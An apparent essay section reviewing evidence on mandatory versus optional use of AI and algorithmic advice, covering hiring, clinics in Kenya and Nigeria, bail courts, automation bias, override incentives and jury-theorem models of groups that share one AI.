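Research on hiring gives the clearest field evidence that advice can help even when people are free to reject it. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could overrule the ratings. Employees hired with the test stayed about 15 percent longer than those hired without it.

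The same study also supports a stricter rule. Some managers often made exceptions, for example by hiring a yellow applicant when a green one was available. Among managers with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions hired employees who left sooner. If these managers had been good at spotting talent that the test missed, their employees should have stayed at least as long as other managers' employees. An employer may care about more than how long people stay, but retention matters a great deal in jobs with high turnover.

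### Clinics in Kenya and Nigeria

AI Consult, a tool at Penda Health's primary care clinics in Kenya, uses a language model to check clinicians' notes during a visit. Korom and colleagues (2025) describe its three signals in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. A green signal means the model has found no problem. A yellow signal offers advice that the clinician may leave unopened. A red signal marks a serious concern, which the clinician must look at before continuing but may then ignore.

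That study covered nearly 40,000 visits. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. A randomised trial at Penda, published in Nature Medicine in 2026, then tested whether patients' health improved. Better records and treatment plans did not reduce treatment failures in this trial, which Ranji cited in reply to the JAMA essay. The trial included 9,691 patients treated by 103 clinicians, and treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in one group and 2.0 percent in the other.

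With so few failures, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. If the two groups were equal in size, chance could produce a gap of about half a percentage point, roughly a quarter of all the failures. Many patients in primary care also recover whatever the clinician does. Less encouragingly, the AI may have improved the notes more than the care. A clinician warned about a missing detail may write it down without treating the patient any differently, and a reviewer who sees only the notes will still rate the visit higher.

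In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck and colleagues (2026) tested for this problem at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a plan for each patient, received a language model's comments and decided whether to revise the plan. As with Penda's red signals, they had to receive the advice but didn't have to follow it. They changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients, and doctors who later read the notes preferred the revised plans. But doctors who examined the same patients in person saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests gave mixed results.

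The Nigerian health workers responded to advice far more than Virginia's judges did, so people ignoring the AI doesn't explain the lack of improvement. The result also casts doubt on studies that judge AI-assisted care from written records, including the earlier one at Penda. The model received only what the health workers had written, so it could not detect symptoms they had missed.

### People with AI against AI alone

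Most of these studies test only whether people decide better with advice than without it, not whether they do better than AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 and compared people using AI with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people without it, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person with AI would rank at about the 41st percentile of scores from the better of the two working alone.

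Combining people with AI gave more accurate results than either alone when the people were more accurate to begin with, but worse results than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Combinations also tended to lose accuracy on tasks that involved choosing between options, as judges and diagnosing doctors do, and to do better on creative tasks such as writing.

Laboratory studies of risk scores show one way this happens. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment in which people changed their prediction in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, the advice made people more accurate, but still significantly less accurate than the algorithm. In the 100-case formula, they accepted too few of the sound corrections to score as well as they would have by always following the advice.

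In Dane County the judges were better than the tool, so Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest that the advice should have helped. It had no detectable benefit, perhaps because judges changed so few decisions.

Comparing advised decisions with the better of the person alone and the AI alone sets a demanding standard, because a legislature often won't know in advance which is better. Suppose judges score 70 alone, and a new tool is equally likely to score 80 or 60 in local courts. If judges who consult it would score 76 in the first case and 68 in the second, requiring them to consult it gives an average score of 72, while requiring them to follow it gives only 70. Consulting is safer until the court has tested the tool. If the tool scores 80 in the test, requiring judges to follow it is better.

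AI has improved a lot since the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. It now does better than people on many more tasks, so there are more decisions that adding a person could make worse. In the study of 461 real visits that supporters of obedience cite, doctors made worse recommendations than the AI, which suggests that this is already happening in parts of medicine. But newer systems also explain their answers better and can respond to questions, so people may have become better at using them. The older experiments can't show which change matters more.

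### What the studies did not compare

The field studies differ in what they required people to do, but most used a similar comparison.

| Setting | What decision-makers had to do | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia sentencing | Consider worksheets that included the score | No score |
| Kentucky bail, 2011 law | Consider the score, with release as the default | The years before the law |
| Dane County bail | Receive a printed recommendation | No recommendation |
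| Hiring in 15 firms | Receive test ratings | No test |
| Penda clinics | View the most serious warnings | No AI tool |
| Nigerian clinics | Receive comments before settling the plan | The same worker's first plan |

Almost all of these studies compare advice with no advice. A legislature considering a requirement needs a comparison between people who must consult a tool and people who may. Kentucky comes closest, because its risk scores were available before the law required judges to consult them. But the law also made release the default, so the results can't separate the effect of the requirement from the effect of the default.

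A few experiments have randomly assigned the rule for using advice, including Dietvorst and colleagues' forecasting study and the pilot study on ethical dilemmas. Their participants had little at stake and no caseload, supervisor or voters to consider. No court or hospital is known to have randomly assigned its staff to optional advice, compulsory advice or a requirement to explain departures from the advice.

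Many of the tools are also out of date. Virginia's original score was a points table designed around 2000, and the language models in the clinical trials were weaker than those available in late 2026. Better models should give doctors fewer wrong suggestions and more useful ones, so the disappointing results from Kenya and Nigeria may not hold for newer models.

Courts may benefit less from better models, because the information on a worksheet limits how well anyone can predict. Stevenson and Doleac's machine-learning score explained less than 3 percent of the variation in who reoffended, and it sorted offenders about as well as the official points table. They also cite a study in which a rule using only age and previous missed court dates predicted failures to appear nearly as well as machine-learning models with 64 pieces of information. A stronger AI that read the whole case file might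 do better, but it could also rely on the same irrelevant details that mislead judges.

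## Whether people told to use AI stop checking it

Judges in Virginia and Kentucky ignored much of the advice they had to consider. Required use can also lead to the opposite problem, where people stop checking the advice and accept its mistakes. A rule can contribute to this by making people look at the AI's answer in hundreds of cases where it is right, until checking seems pointless. It can also make disagreeing with the AI riskier or more trouble than agreeing, so people let mistakes pass even when they notice them.

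### How checking declines

Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, attributes complacency mainly to how people divide their attention. A nurse who has to answer the phone, prepare a drip and check an AI's reading of a heart trace will neglect whichever job seems to be going well, and an AI that is usually right nearly always seems to be working well. The review found automation bias in teams as well as individuals, so adding a second person doesn't guarantee that anyone will check the AI.

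According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians are least likely to catch an error when the system has generally been reliable and they are handling several tasks at once at the end of a shift. Automation bias also seems to be strongest when the system labels a case normal. That is worrying because an all-clear gives a busy doctor no particular spot on the scan to recheck. An AI may confidently report a low risk of cancer for an unfamiliar kind of patient, and the doctor may then stop considering other diagnoses.

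When errors are rare, each one also takes longer to catch. Suppose a check takes five minutes and catches 80 percent of the AI's mistakes. If the AI is wrong in one case in 10, a person catches a mistake about once an hour. If it is wrong in one case in 500, catching one takes 625 checks, or 52 hours. Someone with other patients waiting could reasonably decide to use those hours elsewhere, unless a single mistake would be very serious. People therefore have less reason to check a more accurate AI, although fewer mistakes may get through overall.

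Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that complacency often seems to explain why people miss a machine's errors, when the real cause is the complicated way they decide under uncertainty. A radiologist might study a scan closely, find a faint shadow that could be a tumour, and dismiss it because the computer didn't mark it. Telling her to pay more attention wouldn't help, because she had already checked the scan and seen the shadow.

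### When disagreeing is risky

People may also accept advice they believe is wrong, because rejecting it could get them into trouble. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model this mathematically. In their main example, a judge must either jail a defendant before trial or release them. Let *c* be the harm of jailing someone who would have behaved well, and *h* the harm of releasing someone who then offends or misses court. A judge who cares only about these harms releases the defendant if the probability of trouble is no higher than

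*c*/(*c* + *h*).

Now suppose an algorithm has recommended jail. If the judge releases the defendant anyway and it goes wrong, the judge also suffers a personal loss *d*, such as an audit or a public outcry. The cut-off falls to

*c*/(*c* + *h* + *d*).

If *c* is 1, *h* is 3 and *d* is 2, the cut-off falls from 25 percent to about 17 percent. A judge who puts the risk at 20 percent after hearing the defendant and considering the recommendation will therefore order jail despite believing that release would be better. The court loses the benefit of whatever the judge learned from the hearing, which was a reason for having a judge decide.

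The judge may also face a penalty for wrongly jailing someone the algorithm recommended releasing. If that penalty is 1, the cut-off after a recommendation to release rises to 40 percent. A judge who puts the risk between 17 and 40 percent will then do whatever the algorithm recommends.

McLaughlin and Spiess also suggest a psychological reason why people may be reluctant to override an algorithm. People tend to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and they may measure losses against the algorithm's recommendation. A doctor could then regret an override that turned out badly more than an equally bad decision that followed the advice, even if nobody else found out.

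In the model, the penalty applies only when an override turns out badly, whereas a requirement to explain overrides adds a burden to every one. If writing the reasons for a release is a burden of 0.2 on the same scale, the cut-off falls from 25 to 20 percent even if nobody punishes mistakes. The burden is probably greater in the Chinese courts where judges must explain themselves to their superiors.

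The model is purely theoretical, but Albright's study of Kentucky bail supports part of it. A recommendation that added no information about a defendant's risk still made judges considerably more lenient. The model also shows that a low override rate can have different causes. Hospital doctors who almost never reject the AI's advice may have stopped looking for mistakes, or they may see the mistakes but be afraid to act. More training might help with the first problem but would do little about the second.

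### Advice on request and advice that people can't avoid

The film quiz by Marcoccia and colleagues comes closest to showing whether advice people can't avoid does more harm than advice they can ask for. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, so that the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always make up a wrong answer. If the AI were reliable, it would be hard to tell whether people who accepted its answers were being careless or had sensibly decided to trust it.

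In the first experiment, people answered "I don't know" or the equivalent 36 percent of the time without the AI and 6 percent of the time when they could ask it. The tool failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded wrong answers, and those figures were 44 and 3 percent. In a third experiment, people rated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, averaging 30 without the AI and 76 with it.

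The last two experiments differed mainly in whether people could ask for the advice or saw it automatically. In each, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know", and were reminded of these payoffs at every question.

| How advice appeared | Paid for accuracy | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
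|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| On request | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Always shown | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Always shown | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Access to the AI encouraged people to guess when they had no idea, and also made them miss questions they would have got right without it. When people were not paid, the number of correct answers fell by about 60 percent if they could request advice and about 74 percent if they always saw it. When they were paid, it fell by about 41 and 48 percent, respectively.

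Payment therefore helped only partly. Paid participants asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for unpaid ones, and accepted less of it. But they still did much worse than people without the AI. Based on the figures in the table, a paid participant who could request advice would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for one without the AI.

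Unavoidable advice looks slightly worse than advice on request, but the two experiments used different participants at different times, so the gap may be due to chance. Most people asked for the advice when they had the choice, so the results are better evidence against giving people an unreliable adviser than against making them look at one. Still, some paid participants protected themselves by asking less often, and a requirement to consult the adviser would prevent that.

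Film trivia also differs from the decisions that rules usually cover. A judge can't answer "I don't know", but can adjourn or order a report, and a doctor can order another test. Judges and doctors may do these things less often if an AI's confident answer makes them feel they know enough, though the experiments didn't test this. Newer models also make fewer of these mistakes. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people are as likely to stop admitting ignorance when the AI is usually right.

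### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) made an AI accurate on some questions and wrong on others. They define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny, so that it replaces both intuition and careful thought. They distinguish this from using a calculator to do a sum, where the person delegates one step but still controls the reasoning.

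Their three experiments had 1,372 participants and used puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. Participants could consult a chatbot and did so on more than half of the questions. Hidden instructions determined whether it gave the right answer.

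In the first experiment, people with the chatbot scored 25 percentage points higher than people without it when it was accurate, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using it also made people more confident, even after errors. People who trusted AI more, enjoyed hard thinking less or scored lower on a test of reasoning ability were more likely to accept the chatbot's answers without checking them.

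These results are in one way more troubling than those from the film quiz, because people who accept a wrong answer to a puzzle like the bat and ball have skipped an easy check. Someone who has never seen a film can't check what the AI says about it, but anyone can check the bat-and-ball answer in a few seconds by adding up the two prices.

On the other hand, surrendering can still improve accuracy on average. If the chatbot is right on a share *q* of questions, the average change in accuracy is 25*q* − 15(1 − *q*) points, which is positive when *q* is above 37.5 percent. With a chatbot that is right 90 percent of the time, people would gain 21 points on average while checking very little. This assumes that they respond to each answer in the same way whatever the chatbot's record, but they would probably trust a better one more and so lose more when it was wrong. Supporters of required consultation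 can argue that it improves decisions even if people surrender, but they can't also claim that the person is an effective safeguard against the AI's mistakes.

### People who kept checking

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County did better than the laboratory results might suggest. From August 2016 to December 2017, a software fault gave some calls the wrong risk score, often because database queries returned zeros by mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and saw what workers had done when the tool was wrong. An experimenter could not ethically have given false scores to people deciding whether to investigate child abuse.

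Hotline workers were good at noticing when a score was too low. Among calls that showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher and about 30 percent of the others. Social workers who visited the families offered services to more than half of those with wrongly low scores, but to only 15 percent of the others they visited in that range. The hotline workers had apparently seen danger that the displayed score did not reflect.

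The workers were worse at rejecting scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of all calls labelled "mandatory", and 57 percent of those that had the label only because of the fault. Rejecting the label required a supervisor's approval, so workers may have followed it partly because disagreeing was harder. Some of the wrongly labelled calls may also have deserved a visit, since workers investigated about 45 percent of calls overall.

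De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the workers didn't simply obey the tool. They could still see the county's records, which often contained the correct information, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. The tool also gave them only a number, without an explanation that might have persuaded them to skip the records. The researchers could not test these explanations separately, and most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones. But the study involved trained staff making real decisions, so it is better evidence about officials than a film quiz is.

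Doctors can also improve on bad advice. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 critical care physicians written cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The doctors chose how much fluid to give and whether to use drugs that raise blood pressure. A panel of five experts had already rated every option. Doctors who saw a single AI recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3 percent of the time. If they had always followed the AI, they would have done so only 31.8 percent of the time. Doctors without AI did so 47.1 percent of the time, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

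The doctors chose the AI's exact recommendation more often than unaided doctors chose the same treatment. There was no clear sign that they did this less when the recommendation was poor, but many responded to poor advice by choosing a similar, better treatment, perhaps with a little more or less fluid. One doctor said the AI made them think more about the patient because it felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

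Less prescriptive advice did not protect doctors' own reasoning, although the researchers had also expected that it would. Doctors chose optimally 47.9 percent of the time when they saw two or three options to consider, and 42.9 percent of the time when they saw options to avoid. Some doctors complained that conflicting options were confusing.

This experiment shows that doctors can catch errors when they are concentrating, but not that they will keep doing so. Each doctor saw at most six cases, without a ward to run, and the AI was often wrong, whereas it would seem more reliable in ordinary use. When the researchers tested it on the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations did better overall than the original doctors' decisions, but that advantage disappeared in several kinds of complex case. A doctor who had used it on routine patients for months could have learned to trust it by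 the time a complex case came up in which it was wrong.

### Making people answer for accuracy

Perhaps the simplest remedy is to hold people responsible for being right. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), cited by Marcoccia and colleagues, found that people who had to answer for their accuracy relied less on automated aids and followed fewer wrong recommendations. The payments in the film quiz had a similar effect. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the finding matters for judges and other officials whose decisions are public.

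This is very different from holding people responsible for disagreeing, which Nevada could be doing when it inquires into rejected drafts. If Nevada instead checked a random sample of all decisions, accepting a wrong draft would be as risky as rejecting a good one.

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people who were paid for correct answers and told after each answer whether they were right gained even more from an accurate chatbot. But a wrong chatbot still made them less accurate, so payment and feedback did not fully stop them from accepting wrong answers.

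The main difficulty is finding out who was right, since a court that jails a defendant has no answer sheet like the one for the film quiz. An office could mix in old cases whose outcomes it knows and attach wrong advice to some of them. Staff would then see errors more often than the AI normally makes them, which might keep them alert, but they would spend part of each week on closed cases.

### Answering before seeing the advice

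Another remedy is to make people record their own answer before they see the AI's, as Wu and Lin propose for Shanghai's judges. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested this and several ways of withholding advice. They asked 1,096 people, recruited online, to estimate the risk that defendants would break the terms of their release before trial. The courts had released all of these defendants, so the researchers knew whether each had broken the terms. Everyone gave an estimate first, and the groups differed in the cases for which they then saw an algorithm's estimate and could change their own.

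| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Accuracy score (1 is perfect) | How often they adopted a different estimate exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| Always | 0.770 | 30.5% |
| In randomly chosen cases | 0.755 | 68.3% |
| When a second program predicted it would help | 0.781 | 73.5% |
| Only when it really was more accurate | 0.825 | 72.3% |

The score is 1 minus the average squared error, and the algorithm alone scored about 0.80. People who answered first and then always saw the advice did better than people without advice, but worse than the algorithm. They adopted its estimate in fewer than a third of the cases where it differed from theirs. People who have committed to an answer can be slow to give it up, even when the AI's answer is better.

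*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) also reports that "cognitive forcing", measures that make people think before accepting an AI's answer, significantly reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance. Buçinca and colleagues tested measures of this kind in 2021. If the AI is more accurate than the people using it, they can easily lose more by refusing good advice than they gain by catching bad advice.

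Having people answer before they see the AI's advice does not fully protect good judgments either. Noti and Chen looked at data from an earlier experiment in which this arrangement had produced more accurate predictions than the others tested. In 36 percent of cases, people's first estimates were better than the algorithm's, but in about a third of those cases people made their estimate worse after seeing the algorithm's.

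The first answer can also become less independent with practice. People who worked without the algorithm predicted a defendant's risk as zero 10.5 percent of the time, and these predictions were more accurate than their others. The algorithm never predicted zero, and people who saw its estimate every time almost stopped doing so too, even in the answers they gave before seeing it. They had begun to imitate the algorithm, even when their own judgment would have been better.

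The remedy also takes time, because people must do the whole job themselves before they see the AI's advice. Recording a provisional view might take a minute for a judge who would read the file anyway. But in Nevada's unemployment appeals, requiring the referee to decide first would eliminate most of the time savings the AI is meant to provide.

### Giving advice only when it is likely to help

Noti and Chen's results suggest that showing people AI advice only in some cases can work better than requiring them to consult it in every case. They trained a second program on people's earlier predictions to identify when the algorithm was likely to be more accurate than the person. This program showed the algorithm's estimate in only 37 percent of cases, and it was right about whether to show it 74 percent of the time. People who received this selective advice were more accurate than people who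 always saw the advice, and they adopted it more than twice as often when they did see it.

This may be partly because people take advice more seriously when they see it less often. Among people who received advice at random, those who happened to receive it less often followed it more closely. But the group that received advice at random was still less accurate overall than the group that always saw it, so withholding advice helps only if the program chooses the right cases.

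However, people who received selective advice missed more of the defendants who broke their release terms. If we count everyone with an estimated risk above 30 percent as high-risk, they wrongly rated 51 percent of these defendants as low-risk, compared with 42 percent for people who always saw the advice. They also raised fewer false alarms, wrongly rating 23 percent of the defendants who kept their terms as high-risk, compared with 38 percent. Among 100 defendants of whom about a third break the terms, that means roughly three more missed offenders and ten fewer false alarms. Selective advice is therefore worse if missing an offender does more than about three times as much harm as a false alarm.

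Withholding advice also changes how people respond to the advice they still get, and the effect varies from person to person. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight personal finance decisions. Some participants had an AI that advised on every decision. The others were told that the AI would advise only when its input would be useful, but the researchers had randomly chosen the two decisions on which it stayed silent. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions.

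On those last two, people who rated themselves as financially expert accepted 53.3 percent of the advice if the AI had sometimes given no advice, compared with 38.2 percent if it had always advised. Among everyone else, acceptance fell from 73.4 to 68.1 percent, though that drop could be due to chance. Constant advice seems to tire people who trust their own judgment, because they have to keep comparing it with what they already think. Their acceptance declined over the session even though the advice was always sound. Virginia's judges also followed their risk score less as the years passed. Requiring experts to see advice on every case may likewise lead them to follow it less.

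This experiment shows that experts may accept more good advice if they don't receive it all the time. Because the AI never gave bad advice, the experiment can't show whether withholding advice some of the time makes people better at catching mistakes.

McLaughlin and Spiess give another reason for withholding advice. In their model, a judge who receives no recommendation can use everything learned at the hearing without fear of a penalty for departing from one. They suggest that the algorithm should output "don't know" when its prediction is uncertain. The court would lose some information, but mostly in cases where the algorithm's advice would have been of little use.

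Withholding advice could create a new kind of complacency, however. If judges know that the AI gives advice only when it assesses their decision as wrong, they may take the absence of advice as approval. Noti and Chen's program withheld advice in some cases where the algorithm would have improved the prediction, and a judge who felt reassured would have no reason to look at those cases again. Showing advice selectively also lets whoever runs the system control when judges receive advice, as well as what it says.

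### Second opinions

People might check AI advice more carefully if someone else disagreed with it. Lu and colleagues tested this by asking participants to decide whether film reviews were positive or negative. All of them saw an AI's answer, and some also saw a second opinion. In the first two experiments, which had 428 and 516 participants, this second group always saw the second opinion. They followed less of the AI's wrong advice, but they also rejected more of its right advice. In the first experiment, they took longer and became more confident in their correct decisions, but their accuracy didn't significantly change. It made little difference whether the second opinion supposedly came from a person or another AI.

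Disagreement between an AI and a second adviser can mislead. Suppose the AI is right 80 percent of the time, the second adviser is right 70 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. On yes-or-no questions, they will disagree in 38 cases out of 100. The AI will be right in 24 of these and the second adviser in 14, so someone who abandons the AI's answer whenever they disagree ends up with ten fewer correct answers. The disagreement is useful only if it makes the person look at the evidence again and work out which adviser is right.

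In a third experiment, 336 participants could choose whether to ask for a second opinion. On average, this no longer slowed them down. Those who asked at least once accepted less wrong advice without rejecting more right advice, but only when the second opinion usually agreed with the AI. Across all participants, including those who never asked, the earlier trade-off remained. Those who asked may have been more careful to begin with, though the researchers tried to compare them with similar people who had no such option.

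A hospital could require doctors to consult an AI but leave them free to call a colleague when something looks wrong. That would take less time than getting two opinions on every patient, but it depends on doctors noticing problems, and complacent doctors are the least likely to call a colleague.

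## Whether groups that consult the same AI decide better

A second adviser is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the first, and the same is true of the members of a jury, a committee or a parliament. If a rule makes them all consult the same AI, each member may judge better while the group decides worse, because its members start to make the same mistakes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

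In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a theorem about majority votes on yes-or-no questions that have a right answer. The theorem assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above 50 percent, and that voters' errors are independent, meaning that one voter being wrong doesn't change the chance that another is. Under these assumptions, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows (Karge, 2026, *Bridging Dependence*).

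If *n* voters, an odd number, are each right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The sum runs over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*. Each term is the chance that exactly *k* voters are right. If *p* is below 50 percent, larger groups do worse.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in *Jury Theorems*, describe these theorems as the technical core of "epistemic" arguments for democracy, which defend it on the ground that crowds tend to find right answers. The assumption that people judge independently matters most for groups that consult the same AI, because a shared adviser can easily break it.

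### Nine members and one AI

Suppose a nine-member board must decide whether a dam is safe. Each member is right 65 percent of the time, an AI is right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent.

Without the AI, the board is right if at least five of its nine members are. The chances that exactly five, six, seven, eight or nine are right are 21.9, 27.2, 21.6, 10.0 and 2.1 percent, which add up to 82.8 percent. The board therefore does slightly better than the AI, which is right 80 percent of the time, although every member does much worse. If all nine follow the AI, the board is also right 80 percent of the time, and the members' own knowledge has no effect on the decision.

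Suppose each member tosses a coin to decide whether to follow the AI or their own judgement. When the AI is right, each member is right with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.825, and the formula gives the majority a 98.9 percent chance of being right. When the AI is wrong, each member is right with probability 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.325, and the majority's chance falls to 13.2 percent. Overall, the board is right 0.8 × 98.9 + 0.2 × 13.2 = 81.8 percent of the time. Tossing the coin raises each member's accuracy from 65 to 72.5 percent but makes the board slightly less accurate.

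In the last arrangement, members vote before they see the advice, and the board then adds the AI's answer as two extra votes. A majority is six of the 11 votes. When the AI is right, at least four members must agree with it, which happens 94.6 percent of the time. When it is wrong, at least six members must vote against it, which happens 60.9 percent of the time. The board is therefore right 0.8 × 94.6 + 0.2 × 60.9 = 87.9 percent of the time.

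| How the board uses the AI | Board right when the AI is right | Board right when the AI is wrong | Board right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 82.8% | 82.8% | 82.8% |
| Every member follows it | 100% | 0% | 80.0% |
| Each member follows it on a coin toss | 98.9% | 13.2% | 81.8% |
| Members vote first, then it gets two votes | 94.6% | 60.9% | 87.9% |

Two extra votes can change the result only when the members split 5–4, which happens about a third of the time. In those cases the larger side is right only 65 percent of the time, so the AI is more likely to be right. When seven or eight members agree, they are more reliable than the AI, and the board keeps their answer. In effect, the board is required to follow the AI only in close votes. Adding the AI's votes by formula also avoids the problem that people who answer first are slow to accept good advice.

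#### How accurate the AI would have to be

Having every member defer to the AI beats the board's unaided vote when the AI is right more than 82.8 percent of the time. It beats the two-vote arrangement only if the AI's accuracy is above 91.9 percent, and the coin toss only if it is above 92.3 percent.

But a more accurate AI should also get more votes. If the AI is right with probability *a*, the best number of votes to give it is about

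ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)) ÷ ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

This comes to 2.2 votes for an AI that is right 80 percent of the time and 3.9 for one that is right 92 percent of the time. If the second AI had four votes, the board would be right 93.7 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent if it deferred to the AI. The AI should outweigh all nine members together only when it is right more than about 99.6 percent of the time.

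The timing and weight of the advice can therefore matter as much as its quality. With the same AI, this board is right 80 percent of the time if everyone obeys it and 87.9 percent of the time if they vote first. To match that improvement if everyone still obeyed the AI, its developer would have to eliminate about 40 percent of its errors.

#### Larger groups

Deference becomes more dangerous as a group grows. Karge describes a standard model in which each voter copies an "opinion leader" with a fixed probability. A large group stays reliable if that probability is below *m*/(1 + *m*), where *m* is a voter's probability of picking the right answer minus the probability of picking the wrong one. For voters who are right 65 percent of the time, *m* is 0.30 and the limit is about 23 percent.

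If a million people voted independently and each was right 65 percent of the time, the majority would almost never be wrong. But if each of them copied the AI a quarter of the time, each would be right only 0.75 × 65 = 48.75 percent of the time when the AI was wrong. The majority would then be wrong almost every time the AI was, so a million people would be about as accurate as one AI. A state that sent every voter the same AI assessment before a referendum would be taking this risk, at least on the factual part of the question.

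#### When members already share errors

Real boards rarely meet Condorcet's assumption even without an AI, since their members read the same reports and often had the same training. Suppose a quarter of the questions are misleading, and each member is right 35 percent of the time on those and 75 percent on the rest. Each member's average is still 65 percent, but the majority is now right only 75.6 percent of the time. If the AI is right 80 percent of the time on both kinds of question, the board does better by obeying it than by voting without it. It still does best by voting first, but the AI should now get four votes, which makes the board right 82.2 percent of the time.

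This changes if the AI learned from the same sources as the members. If it is right 90 percent of the time on ordinary questions and 50 percent on misleading ones, it still averages 80 percent, but no number of extra votes raises the board's accuracy above 80.7 percent. A group that thinks alike gains most from an AI that isn't misled by the same questions.

### How advice changes a crowd

Experiments have found the same conflict between individual and group accuracy. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021), in *Will humans-in-the-loop become borgs?*, studied "unique human knowledge", which is what people know that an AI doesn't. In the earlier example of 100 cases, this is the 8 that only the person gets right. People who received AI advice became more accurate, but their answers grew more alike and they lost some of that knowledge. In simulations based on the experimental data, groups with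 AI advice did far worse than groups without it.

That loss is much larger than the one-point loss in the coin-toss example. But the groups existed only in a simulation, so members couldn't talk each other out of mistakes, and the experiments predate today's much more accurate models. Fügener and colleagues also found that personalising the advice, instead of giving everyone the same advice, worked well for both individuals and crowds.

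In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Park and Tetlock (2024) gave language models the median forecast of a human crowd, and the models' forecasts became 17 to 28 percent more accurate. Averaging the human and machine forecasts was more accurate still. This supports the vote-first arrangement, because the average used two separate judgements, while the advised models had already mixed them. The support is indirect because the models, rather than people, were taking the advice.

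Individuals can also gain a lot from AI advice. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), 991 people answered six forecasting questions and could consult a language model as they worked. Those with a stronger model were 24 to 28 percent more accurate than a control group whose weaker model gave no numerical predictions. Even people given an assistant designed to be overconfident did better than the control group.

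Whether a group benefits from such a gain depends on how much more alike its members' errors become. If *n* people's errors average out to zero, have variance *v* and correlate with each other at *ρ*, the expected squared error of their average forecast is

*v*(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*).

If nine forecasters each have an expected squared error (*v*) of 1, and the correlation between their errors (*ρ*) is 0.2, their average has an expected squared error of 0.29. If an AI cuts *v* by a quarter but doubles the correlation to 0.4, the average's squared error rises to 0.35. With that cut in *v*, the average becomes more accurate only if the correlation stays below about 0.31.

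### Many firms, one algorithm

Employers who hire from the same pool of applicants also form a group, although they never vote. When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, it is called "algorithmic monoculture". Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that this can lower the overall quality of hiring, even when the algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own recruiters and nothing unexpected happens.

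In their model, two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can rank applicants with its own recruiter or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. Suppose only one of three applicants is excellent. The algorithm ranks her first 65 percent of the time, second 20 percent and last 15 percent. Each recruiter ranks her first 60 percent of the time, second 20 percent and last 20 percent, independently of the other recruiter.

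| Ranking each firm uses | Chance that one of the firms hires the excellent applicant |
|---|---|
| Both use the algorithm | 85% |
| Both use their own recruiters | 88% |
| One uses each | 90% |

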